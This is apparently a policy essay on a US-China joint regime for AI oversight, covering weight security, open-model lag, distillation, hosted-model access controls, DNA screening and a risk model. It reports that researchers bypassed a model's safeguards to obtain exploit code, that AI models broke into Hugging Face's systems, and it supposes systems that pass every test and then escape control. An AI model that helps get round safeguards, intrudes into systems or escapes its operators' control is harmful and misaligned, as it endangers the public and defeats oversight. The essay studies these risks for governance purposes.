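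To prevent theft, Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to give only the staff who need it access to model weights, and to run programmes for spotting disloyal employees. Governments would require simulated break-ins, help companies to vet their staff and warn them about foreign intelligence services. A company could also announce that it has hidden backdoors in its weights, whether or not it has, so that a thief could not trust the stolen weights.

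Hendrycks and colleagues aim to stop only well-resourced terrorists and insiders who would publish a model's weights out of conviction. They think keeping out another superpower is implausible. Doing so could take years, and more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, whom the companies could not remove without driving talent abroad. The sponsors would therefore probably end up holding some of each other's models. A thief could then steal a model from whichever sponsor guarded it less well, and nobody could get all the copies back. An agency could write a security standard for both sponsors, but it could not check whether either met the standard if their laboratories were exempt from inspection.

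Other states and private groups don't need to steal a model if its weights are published. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model that passes a danger threshold, such as matching the skill of an expert virologist. Each sponsor would enforce the ban at home, and China's part would matter most because its companies publish the strongest open-weight models. The United States has no such standing rule. The Biden administration created an export category for some models' weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration never enforced it and formally abolished it in the November 2026 rule.

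A ban on dangerous releases could fail in three ways. Tests might miss an ability that a model already has or that users could add through further training. A company in a third country might publish a model that neither sponsor would have allowed. And the ban would do nothing about models that people had already downloaded.

### How large the lag is

The most recent measurement, by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model.

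Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI averages the gap on its own index over 2026, while Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate from the British government's AI Security Institute of the gap in hacking skills. *How far behind are open models* compares 17 sets of test questions, some public and some private. The private sets are probably the better guide, because developers can train models on public questions.

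| What the estimate compares | Lag |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Best American open-weight model, same day (Raschka) | 177 days |
| Leading open-weight models, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Hacking skills, August 2026 (AI Security Institute) | 4–7 months |
| Hacking skills, October 2026 (Lee and Barry) | 6–7 months |
| Public test questions (*How far behind are open models*) | 4–6 months |
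| Private test questions (*How far behind are open models*) | 8–10 months |

The true lag is probably somewhat longer than these figures, since laboratories often have a capability before they release it. Even so, outsiders usually trail the public frontier by less than a year, and the gap shows no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind this summer.

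The first two rows also show roughly what a Chinese ban on open release would achieve by itself. If Chinese companies had released no open models recently, the best open model on 3 December would probably have been Amazon's Ergo, an American model, and outsiders would have been about six months behind instead of three. To extend the lag much further, the United States would have to stop its own companies from releasing open models too.

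Chinese open-weight models are now good enough for ordinary commercial work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 can do many of the programming tasks on which Anthropic built its business. They also report that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, handles over 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. Fireworks also runs open models from other countries, so this figure is only a rough guide to how widely Chinese models are used.

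### Distillation

Followers can also copy some of a model's abilities without having its weights. They send a hosted model a very large number of questions and train their own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. To limit it, an agency would have to rely mostly on hosting companies to look for accounts that collect answers on a large scale, close them and warn other companies. The companies would often struggle to tell a distiller from a large customer, particularly if the distiller spread its questions over thousands of accounts.

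In early 2025 OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict the use of their models to build competing ones.

The lag depends on how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate China's own chips, talent and data from what its companies get from the United States, including through distillation, chip smuggling and espionage. They give distillation special attention because it plausibly matters a lot and is relatively easy to fix. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation is a cheap way to start a model reasoning early in training, but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

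Nobody outside the AI companies has the data to settle how much distillation helps Chinese models keep up with American ones. One test would be to block distillation and see whether the gap widened over the next generation of models. A small effect would be hard to see because the gap already varies widely. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

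A condominium would find it awkward to restrict distillation, because the strongest companies behind the frontier come from one of its sponsors. Outsiders can also distil a Chinese open-weight model more easily than a closed one, since they can run it on their own chips, where no hosting company would see them.

### Hosted models and the June 2026 order

A company that hosts a model can see what people ask it, refuse some requests and cut off customers. Hendrycks and colleagues would have companies do all three. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests and would filter both questions and answers. New anonymous accounts would get the strictest limits, while a virologist could get dangerous information by proving who they were and why they needed it. Government testers would try to break these safeguards before release, partly because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons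 is classified. Chan's problem of "safety arbitrage" applies here too, because an attacker refused by American companies could try a Chinese one.

The American government has tried a much blunter form of access control. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for finding and repairing software flaws. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both versions, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both versions for everyone.

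The department acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, prompting it to find a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and that the same standard would essentially halt all new releases by frontier companies. The government's concern is understandable because Fable 5 shared its underlying model with Mythos 5, and only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's hacking skills.

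Anthropic then tested the technique on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the same exploit code. The models tested included Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, which publishes its models' weights. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it is easy to check. If it is right, the order kept foreigners from an ability they could already get elsewhere. Limits on a hosted model can protect only abilities that open-weight models do not yet have, so these limits also lose their value once open-weight models catch up.

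The order lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. DW reported that in return Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future models. Anthropic also added a filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique over 99% of the time, though the filter also refuses harmless requests more often.

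The restrictions are not in force today, and Raschka ranks a successor, Fable 5.2, as the best publicly available model. But Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises. The government's wider framework for access to new models was still secret in October. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that this left it unclear which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with other governments.

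The episode suggests that a joint regime could act quickly. One letter to one company removed a model worldwide within hours, and the department could undo the decision just as easily. No government could do this with published weights. But nationality was a poor guide to danger, and the order also cut off allied countries that were using the models to defend their networks. An agency would do better to check who customers are and what they want to do, with the strictest checks on the most dangerous abilities. Determined attackers would still sometimes get through using stolen accounts or front companies, and Anthropic itself thinks that no developer can make a model completely resistant to such tricks.

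### Physical bottlenecks

Someone with instructions for making a virus would usually still have to order DNA from a company that makes it. Hendrycks and colleagues point to suppliers that screen their customers and refuse orders for known pathogens. An agency could make such checks compulsory everywhere. Each supplier would compare every order with a list of dangerous sequences, confirm that the buyer worked at a real laboratory, and keep records to help investigators notice when someone had split a dangerous sequence between several suppliers.

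National governments would license DNA suppliers, building on Resolution 1540, which already requires every UN member to control materials for biological weapons. Licensing would not require the sponsoring powers to inspect each other's AI laboratories, so it is one of the easier things for them to agree on. It would also remain useful after other actors catch up in AI, since an attacker with a stolen or downloaded model still needs the DNA.

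Screening DNA orders achieves very little if 95% of suppliers do it but an attacker can find out which ones do not. A laboratory can also buy a machine that makes DNA on the premises, so the rules would have to cover the makers of these machines and their materials. And a capable AI model might design a harmful sequence that resembles nothing on the screening list. Suppliers could try to predict what such a sequence does, but they would be less certain of the result than when they match a sequence to the list.

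Cyberattacks have no comparable bottleneck, because the attacker needs only a computer and an internet connection. The best substitute is to let defenders use a new model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, so they can repair software before attackers can download a similar model. On Lee and Barry's estimate, that gives defenders six or seven months after a closed model's public release, plus any time its developer held it back. Large banks and software companies could probably fix their most serious flaws in that time, but many hospitals and water utilities could not.

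## What other countries would be offered, and why they might refuse

Controls on chips, cloud computing and DNA orders work only if other governments apply them at home. The great powers could coerce only a few of these governments, so they would have to offer the rest a reward large enough to cover what they give up, as in Verdier's model of the nuclear regime. An AI regime would offer access to the best models, advanced chips and help with safety. In return, members would limit what their laboratories build and let inspectors into their data centres.

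### What the proposals offer

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge sets out the fullest exchange in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An International AI Agency would write safety standards and check that members kept them. It would also spread the benefits of AI by training people, helping countries build computing infrastructure and running joint projects for the public good. To press states to comply, members of a Secure Chips Agreement would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. A state that came back into compliance could buy again.

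The ban would be narrow. Belfield and colleagues estimate that these chips make up about one in 400,000 of all chips, so a country that refused could still buy chips for phones, cars and ordinary computers. It would still fall behind in AI, because any AI chips it had stockpiled would soon be out of date.

Belfield also describes chips that exchange data with other chips only slowly. A country could run models on them, but it would struggle to link thousands together to train a frontier model. They would suit a regime that wanted outsiders to use AI without building the most dangerous kinds. Chips that need regular permission to keep working would make the offer less attractive, because a foreign government could shut down a member's data centres.

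On paper, Belfield's plan covers the sponsors' own programs. Governments would first make their own companies report frontier training runs in advance, and later accept audits. The agency would then harmonize the national rules. But Belfield expects the agency to begin among American allies and probably without China, because of US-Chinese rivalry, Chinese objections to chip controls and American fears of espionage. Enforcement would also be uneven. The United States could withhold chips from Brazil, say, but only a few chip-making allies could withhold them from the United States, and those allies rely on American military support.

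Allies would get chips and would own part of the frontier program instead of paying for access to its products. Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in a joint public-private project. By 2030 one training run might need five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses, and very few countries could provide that alone.

OpenAI's proposals are much less detailed. On 13 May 2026, hours before Trump met Xi in Beijing, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). The proposal covers leadership and membership, but not whose laboratories inspectors could enter. It would also give China a smaller role than a condominium would, because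 the United States would run the body.

In the *Financial Times* on 1 July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Altman also wants it to "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs", so it would cover American companies, which a strict condominium would leave alone. It may not cover military programs, since one of his models is the IAEA, which policed civilian nuclear energy while the superpowers built up their arsenals. SiliconANGLE also points out that outsiders can see very little of what happens inside a data centre, so it is unclear how anyone would enforce the rules.

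Altman's plan followed a lunch at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, where Trump, other leaders and about a dozen technology executives discussed AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Canada supported the idea, but the lunch produced no binding commitments. The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme (iTnews, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*), which would presumably give some countries better access than others.

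All these plans need Washington to lead, and it may not want to. In September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The plans also leave a gap that a condominium would close, because a country that disliked conditions set only by the United States and its allies could turn to China for models and, increasingly, for chips.

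### Dependence on two suppliers

Closing that gap would leave other countries with no alternative supplier. The American order of June 2026, which made Anthropic withdraw its best models worldwide, had just shown them how quickly they could lose one. The order left them in "an extremely vulnerable position", Zach Meyers of the Brussels think tank CERRE said in Kelvin Chan's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that countries need to "build out and diversify". He had already warned that others could "weaponise" AI against Canadians, according to AFP's *Canada PM unveils AI strategy, warns of foreign dominance* (2026).

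A government's choice depends on how often it expects a cut-off. Count the value of uninterrupted access to the sponsors' models as 1. Let $f$ be the value a country could get without the sponsors, mostly from open-weight models. Let $g$ be what a member would have left after a cut-off, which is lower than $f$ because the member would have built its systems around the sponsors' models. If the sponsors cut it off for a share $p$ of the time, joining is worthwhile only if the limits and inspections cost it less than

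$$(1-f)-p(1-g).$$

Suppose that $f$ is 0.8 and $g$ is 0.4. With no cut-offs, the country would accept limits that reduced the value of access by up to 20%. The June shutdown lasted about 19 days, or 5% of a year, and cut-offs at that rate would lower that maximum to 17%. If the country expected to lose access a third of the time, it would not join even if there were no limits.

Good open-weight models weaken the offer more than a single short shutdown does. If they raise $f$ to 0.95, the country will accept limits only if it loses no more than 2%. If the sponsors blocked the release of all strong open models and $f$ fell to 0.5, it would accept a loss of up to 47%. The sponsors could make their offer more attractive by removing the alternative, but other governments would probably call that coercion.

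Americans and Europeans worry about dependence too. In October 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson, the researcher Lisa Klaassen and former Google head Eric Schmidt argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States and China are building AI empires. Countries that want advanced AI come to depend on one or the other for models, chips and capital, even if neither coerces them. IPP Review, which translated the essay into Chinese, objected that calling China an empire showed Western bias. Schmidt also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, so at least one supporter of keeping AI from rogue actors recognises how much power the suppliers already have.

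### Lost development and no vote

Poorer countries have more to lose from broad limits, because they have not yet had most of the benefits of AI. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (April 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned that raising barriers to entry in the name of national security could stifle AI development worldwide. Xiao was writing about distillation and had American policy in mind, but the argument applies equally to barriers that China helped to build. Qi Haotian's condition, that cooperation should not restrict the spread of AI in general, rests on the same concern. In a commentary for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Li Yan (2026), who directs a technology institute at a Beijing think tank, described chip controls and exclusive rule-making clubs as ways for some countries to lock in their technological dominance.

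Pakistan made the same argument at the UN Security Council in September, warning that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology", according to Roytburg. Pakistan has a motive for saying so, since it belongs to a Chinese-led organisation and American controls limit what it can buy. But Hugging Face, a platform for open models, gave the council a similar warning. OpenAI's models had broken into its systems in July. When its staff tried to use closed American models for defence, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model. Rules meant to stop attackers can therefore leave defenders without help, which is a good reason to include access for defenders in the offer.

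An adviser to a poor country might reply that most of this is about voting rights, which are worth little to a government that cannot test a model. A report from Fudan University in Shanghai takes roughly this view. It argues that the anchor of inclusive governance should be "not seats at the table but capability provision", meaning that developing countries should be able to evaluate models and regulate what they buy. It recommends a multilateral fund for training and equipment, contracts that do not lock buyers into one supplier, and rules that countries with few resources can adopt in stages. The sponsors could offer all of this without giving up their exemption.

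That would not satisfy governments that want a share in decisions. Xi has called for a "consensus-based global governance framework", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), and a consensus of all countries could not produce a regime that exempted two of them unless the rest agreed. Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's, writes that Chinese-American cooperation is not meant to create any form of "G2", in Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

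Chinese scholars mean different things by participation. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, wants every country to help write the rules for military AI, with the major powers leading. But Qi also suggests working through the five permanent members of the Security Council, the same five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts from its ban on nuclear weapons. Beijing might accept a condominium if it were called leadership by responsible powers and the United Nations gave it a formal role.

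### Rules that their authors do not keep

Belfield expects critics to attack a Secure Chips Agreement as they attacked the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for dividing states into those that are allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many advanced chips but have no effective rules for frontier AI, could resent losing access. Belfield also addresses the complaint that the agreement would antagonise China, arguing that existing controls cut off access altogether while the agreement would offer a way to regain it. That is a fair answer for a country already under controls, but not for one that can buy chips freely today.

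The charge of hypocrisy is harder to answer for AI than it was for nuclear weapons because outsiders have already seen accidents in the programs that would be exempt. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists the break-in at Hugging Face and incidents involving Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3. It also notes that the American review of new models before release is nominally "voluntary". A government asked to open its data centres could fairly question why its program was considered more dangerous than the exempt ones.

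As with the nuclear treaty, an unequal regime could still be better than none. Other countries would have the strongest grounds to object to limits on training capable models, because they would give up commercial opportunities that the sponsors would keep. The inequality objection is weakest for a ban on help with biological weapons, which the sponsors' companies can apply to their own customers too.

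### What refusal would look like

The cheapest way to refuse is to download a model such as Kimi K3, which almost any government could afford to run. The Chinese commentator Zhou Li (2026) says such models can be used for a fraction of the price of comparable closed American models, in some cases less than a tenth. According to the American defence website War on the Rocks, China has gained ground in developing countries by presenting itself as a provider of public goods in AI. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, interviewed by the Chinese news site Guancha (2026), expects more American pressure on Chinese models to push competition further into open source.

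A country that refuses in this way still depends on whoever publishes the models. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) thinks China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain free to download. A condominium would make closing them more likely, because China would have to stop its companies from publishing dangerous models. Refusers would then have the models they had already downloaded and whatever companies elsewhere released. These would be good enough for office work for years but would fall steadily further behind the frontier.

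Countries could instead join a rival organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will be based there. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, but no major Western democracy joined. The organisation's stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair through "extensive consultation". Xinhua mentions no inspections or limits, so membership demands far less than a condominium would.

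It may also give them less. *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, an Australian commentary from ASPI, says Xi has promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, but warns them that Beijing's real aim is to export its own rules. If only the 28 other founders shared those places, each would get about 36 a year. China also announced Asia-Pacific cooperation bodies for digital technology, data flows, clean energy and small businesses at November's summit in Shenzhen. The Shanghai news site The Paper (2026) contrasts this approach with Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains.

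The new organisation would make joint oversight with the United States awkward for China, because the organisation's members joined for access to AI and China would now have to help restrict them. China could try to use the organisation to enforce the rules, by offering members training and hosted models in exchange for inspections. That would be one of the few ways to make the regime's offer look less American, but it would also give China a reason to go easy on the organisation's members.

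Richer countries are trying to build their own alternative. In June Canada announced a plan to help middle powers develop AI outside the largest companies, and in September it showcased its AI alliance with Germany at a conference in Montreal (Hogg 2026, *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like*). Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said that countries that did not build at home would have to "rent" from their neighbours (Reynolds 2026, *Build out artificial intelligence here or 'rent' from neighbours*). *Canada's AI Playbook*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the rest of the strategy as narrow laws and separate coalitions for each issue. Canada also supported the US-led coalition at the G7, so it seems to want a stronger bargaining position within the American camp more than it wants to leave.

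### Who could manage without the sponsors

Almost every country could use capable AI without the sponsors' consent, at least for now. Building it is much harder, because a frontier program needs chips, electricity, money and skilled people at once.

Skilled people are the least concentrated of these. The smaller companies invited to the G7 lunch came from Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Britain. All of them build AI products, but none is at the frontier, and Zhou describes Europe's companies as looking for openings mainly in applications.

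The price and supply of electricity rule out some places and favour others. In April 2026 OpenAI paused a project for 8,000 to 31,000 chips in north-east England, because British industrial power costs about four times as much as American or Finnish power and a grid connection takes three to eight years. The Dutch company Nebius is building a 75-megawatt data centre in Finland with room for 60,000 chips. That would be enough to train a strong model, but Belfield projects that the largest training run in 2030 will need 67 times as much power.

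Europe also relies on foreign money and foreign chips. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* that the Japanese investor SoftBank may put up to €75 billion into French data centres, while the European Union's fund for its own AI "gigafactories" is €20 billion. Zhou reports that Europe gets 60% of its AI chips from the American company Nvidia. A data centre in France is therefore only partly independent, since Washington could stop it from replacing its chips.

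Chip production is the most concentrated input. Belfield finds that many steps in making the best chips depend on one to three companies, based in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. China is building its own supply chain, but Belfield thought in 2024 that it was years if not decades from matching them.

| Countries | Main strengths | What they lack | Prospects without the sponsors |
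|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | Essential steps in chip production | Frontier laboratories, American parts of the supply chain | Could not easily build a frontier program, but could bargain hard |
| Canada, France, Germany, Britain | Model companies, skilled people, some cheap power | Their own advanced chips, enough capital | Could train models behind the frontier while chip sales continue |
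| United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Money, large chip purchases | Their own advanced chips, leading laboratories | Would fall behind within a few years of a ban |
| Smaller members of the Shanghai organisation, such as Laos | Open models, Chinese training | Chips, large data centres, model companies | Could run downloaded models but not build comparable ones |

The middle powers would do better together than separately. They could build a serious program from Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese chip factories, Canadian and French AI companies, and Nordic electricity. But they would have to pay for it, agree on who controlled it, and replace American software and chip designs, while the United States could threaten to withdraw military support. A joint program seems capable of staying a year or two behind the frontier, but not of matching it.

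Most refusals would do the regime little harm. If Laos stayed out, the sponsors would mainly need its police to act against criminals, and Resolution 1540 already gives Laos similar duties for biological weapons. A French refusal could do much more harm if a French company then published a dangerous model that the sponsors had forbidden their own companies to release. A country that rented out large data centres without checking its customers would also be a problem.

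The countries in the chip supply chain could do the most damage by refusing. The regime's strongest threat is to withhold chips, which would require the cooperation of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, all of them outsiders in a strict condominium. They would probably ask for something close to a sponsor's rights in return. Taiwan is the hardest case because its factories make the best chips and Beijing, which regards Taiwan as part of China, would resist any agreement that treated it as a separate party.

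## What risk remains in the leading powers' own programs

Suppose every government, including those of chip-making countries, enforced the controls. Terrorists and third states would then struggle to get dangerous AI, but the American and Chinese programs would carry on as before. A simple model gives an idea of how much danger would remain.

### A model of the yearly risk

The five sources of catastrophe fall into three groups. Let $o$ be the yearly risk from outsiders, through non-state misuse or third-state programs. Let $s$ be the risk from the sponsors' own programs, through deliberate misuse or loss of control, and $w$ the risk from conflict between the sponsors. A regime of effectiveness $e$ removes that fraction of the outsiders' risk. If it changes nothing else, the total yearly risk is

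$$R = (1-e)\,o + s + w.$$

If that total stays constant, the chance of getting through $n$ years without a catastrophe is $\exp(-nR)$. This formula spreads the risk evenly over each year, which gives almost the same answer as multiplying the yearly chances of avoiding one.

If outsiders account for a risk of 1% a year, the sponsors' programs for 1% and conflict for 0.5%, the total without a regime is 2.5% and the chance of 20 safe years is about 61%. A regime that removes 80% of the outsiders' risk lowers the total to 1.7% and raises that chance to about 71%. If outsiders accounted for 2 of the 2.5 points, the same regime would raise it to about 84%. Nobody has measured any of these rates, but the comparison shows that the regime's benefit depends heavily on how much of the risk comes from outsiders.

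| Yearly risk from outsiders | Yearly risk from sponsors and their conflicts | 20 safe years, no regime | 20 safe years, 80% effective | 20 safe years, fully effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.0% | 61% | 66% | 67% |
| 1.0% | 1.5% | 61% | 71% | 74% |
| 2.0% | 0.5% | 61% | 84% | 90% |

Perfect enforcement would not end the acute risk in any of these cases unless something else also lowered the risk from the sponsors' own programs and conflicts. In the middle row, that risk is 1.5% a year and would have to fall fifteenfold to reach 0.1%. Even in the bottom row, it is 0.5% a year, which adds up to a 22% chance of catastrophe over fifty years.

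The regime might also change that share. In the middle row it removes 0.8 percentage points a year, so it would do more harm than good if it led the sponsors to race harder and raised their own risk from 1.5% to above 2.3%. It could also make them less likely to fight. If cooperation halved the risk of conflict, the total would fall to 1.45%, slightly lower than with perfect enforcement alone.

### The case that policing outsiders could be enough

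In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, and that continued invention will almost certainly lead to devastation unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, Bostrom argues, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake, and some people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

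Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability and illustrates them mainly with nuclear weapons, climate change and physics experiments. The table adds a possible AI example for each type.

| Type | What goes wrong | Possible AI example | What a condominium would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, "easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | A model helps an amateur make a pandemic virus | Restrain them directly |
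| Type 2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful actors gain by doing something hugely destructive | A government strikes its rival's data centres before it falls behind | Little, unless the sponsors restrain themselves |
| Type 2b, "worse global warming" | Many actors each do a little damage, which adds up | Thousands of companies each give AI systems slightly too much control | Little |
| Type 0, "surprising strangelets" | A technology has a hidden danger that even cooperating actors miss | A system passes every test and then escapes control | Limit the number of places where it could happen |

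Type 1 is the strongest case for a condominium. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He suggests that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, may be impossible to deter from using such a weapon. The only protection would be to catch them beforehand. Every country would have to do this, because any that refused would become a base for attacks on the rest. The sponsors could police their own populations and press other governments to do the same. Bostrom allows that, in theory, one superpower could be dominant enough to impose such a scheme in an emergency. If AI makes mass destruction this easy, outsiders will soon account for most of the danger.

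Governments, unlike such people, have cities and power to lose. The United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads and never used them against each other. Bostrom notes that scholars dispute how much luck this took, but he also reports a common view among strategists that attacking was pointless because some weapons, mainly those on submarines, would survive a first strike. If the two AI powers deter each other equally well, conflict and deliberate attack add little to the total risk. Deterrence doesn't prevent accidents, though, because a Chinese threat can't make an American system safe.

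A condominium would also leave fewer programs to make safe. If each frontier program had a 0.1% yearly chance of losing control of a dangerous system, ten programs in two countries would produce a risk of about 1% a year, and thirty programs in fifteen countries about 3%. By preventing the spread, the sponsors would avoid the extra two percentage points without admitting inspectors to their own laboratories. Any new safety method would also need to reach only ten programs, in countries whose engineers already know how to use it.

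An oversight regime might not need to last forever. In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability can close if protection becomes good enough to keep the damage acceptable. While outsiders lagged behind, the sponsors could repair software, speed up vaccine production and improve the detection of new diseases. These defences would limit the harm from a runaway AI as well as from terrorists, so they might also reduce the risk from the sponsors' own programs. Each sponsor also has its own reasons to be careful, since an accident would probably hurt the country where it happened.

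Stopping 80% of attackers may remove less than 80% of the risk, so this case is weaker than it looks. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would cut Type-1 risk by only 5–10%. Nobody knows whether it would take one attacker or a thousand to devastate civilisation with a new technology. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if the original number was enough and half that number is not. The thresholds that meet this condition span $\log_{10} 2$, or about 0.3, orders of magnitude. If every order of magnitude is equally likely, the chance that the true threshold is among them is 10% for a range of three orders of magnitude and 5% for a range of six.

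By the same reasoning, once mass destruction is easy and many people would attempt it, a regime that kept the technology from four attackers in five would remove only 12–23% of the risk. To remove 80% over the narrower range, it would have to stop all but one attacker in 250. While mass destruction is still hard and attempts are rare, stopping four attackers in five removes close to 80% of the risk. Chip controls, model security and DNA screening would therefore become less effective as Type-1 dangers become severe, which is when the case for them is strongest.

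### Why the danger starts at the frontier

The sponsors would be building the most capable systems, which are the ones most likely to escape their operators' control. Leading developers also encounter new kinds of failure first, before anyone knows what to test for. A regime that inspected only outsiders would therefore concentrate on programs whose failures the sponsors had probably already seen. Outsiders would get some warning of those failures if the sponsors shared what they learned.

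Racing makes careful governments take risks they would rather avoid. Bostrom imagines that the scientists building the first atomic bomb had found a 1% chance that it would ignite the atmosphere, and would have needed ten years to be certain. They would have wanted everyone to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Bostrom classes this as Type-2a because rivalry drives them to proceed. It would be a Type-0 accident only if they would have chosen to proceed even when they could coordinate.

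A government that takes AI risk seriously can fall into the same trap. Suppose its leader thinks that a year's pause would lower the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% but raise the chance of losing the lead from 10% to 30%. If losing the lead seems a twentieth as bad as a catastrophe, the pause removes half a point of catastrophe risk but adds the equivalent of a full point, so the leader carries on. If the rival paused too, the extra chance of losing the lead would largely disappear, and pausing would be the better choice. But a bargain to leave each other's programs alone rules out a joint pause.

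The frontier also determines what outsiders will have later, after the lag that separates the best models from those anyone can download. If the sponsors keep advancing, the same controls have to hold back more dangerous capabilities each year. Suppose that progress multiplies the outsiders' uncontrolled risk by $g$ a year. The risk that gets past the controls climbs back to its original level after

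$$t = \frac{\ln\big(1/(1-e)\big)}{\ln g}$$

years. If the risk doubles every year, controls that remove 80% of it buy 2.3 years, and controls that remove 95% buy 4.3. To keep the outsiders' risk constant, the regime would have to halve the fraction that gets through every year.

Hacking shows the problem most clearly. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the company's Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time OpenAI had given any model that rating. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind the frontier, as they have been recently, one could have similar skills by the spring of 2027. Defenders need frontier models to find the flaws in their own systems, so stopping frontier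 development would also have drawbacks, but slowing it would give them longer to prepare.

### The danger of concentrated power

A condominium gives two governments more power over everyone else, which they could misuse. Bostrom argues for stronger policing and global governance but also lists their dangers. Better surveillance could help despots protect themselves from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views. Global governance could create a single point of failure, because a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Bostrom does not weigh these dangers against the benefits, but he warns readers not to conclude that the dangers are minor.

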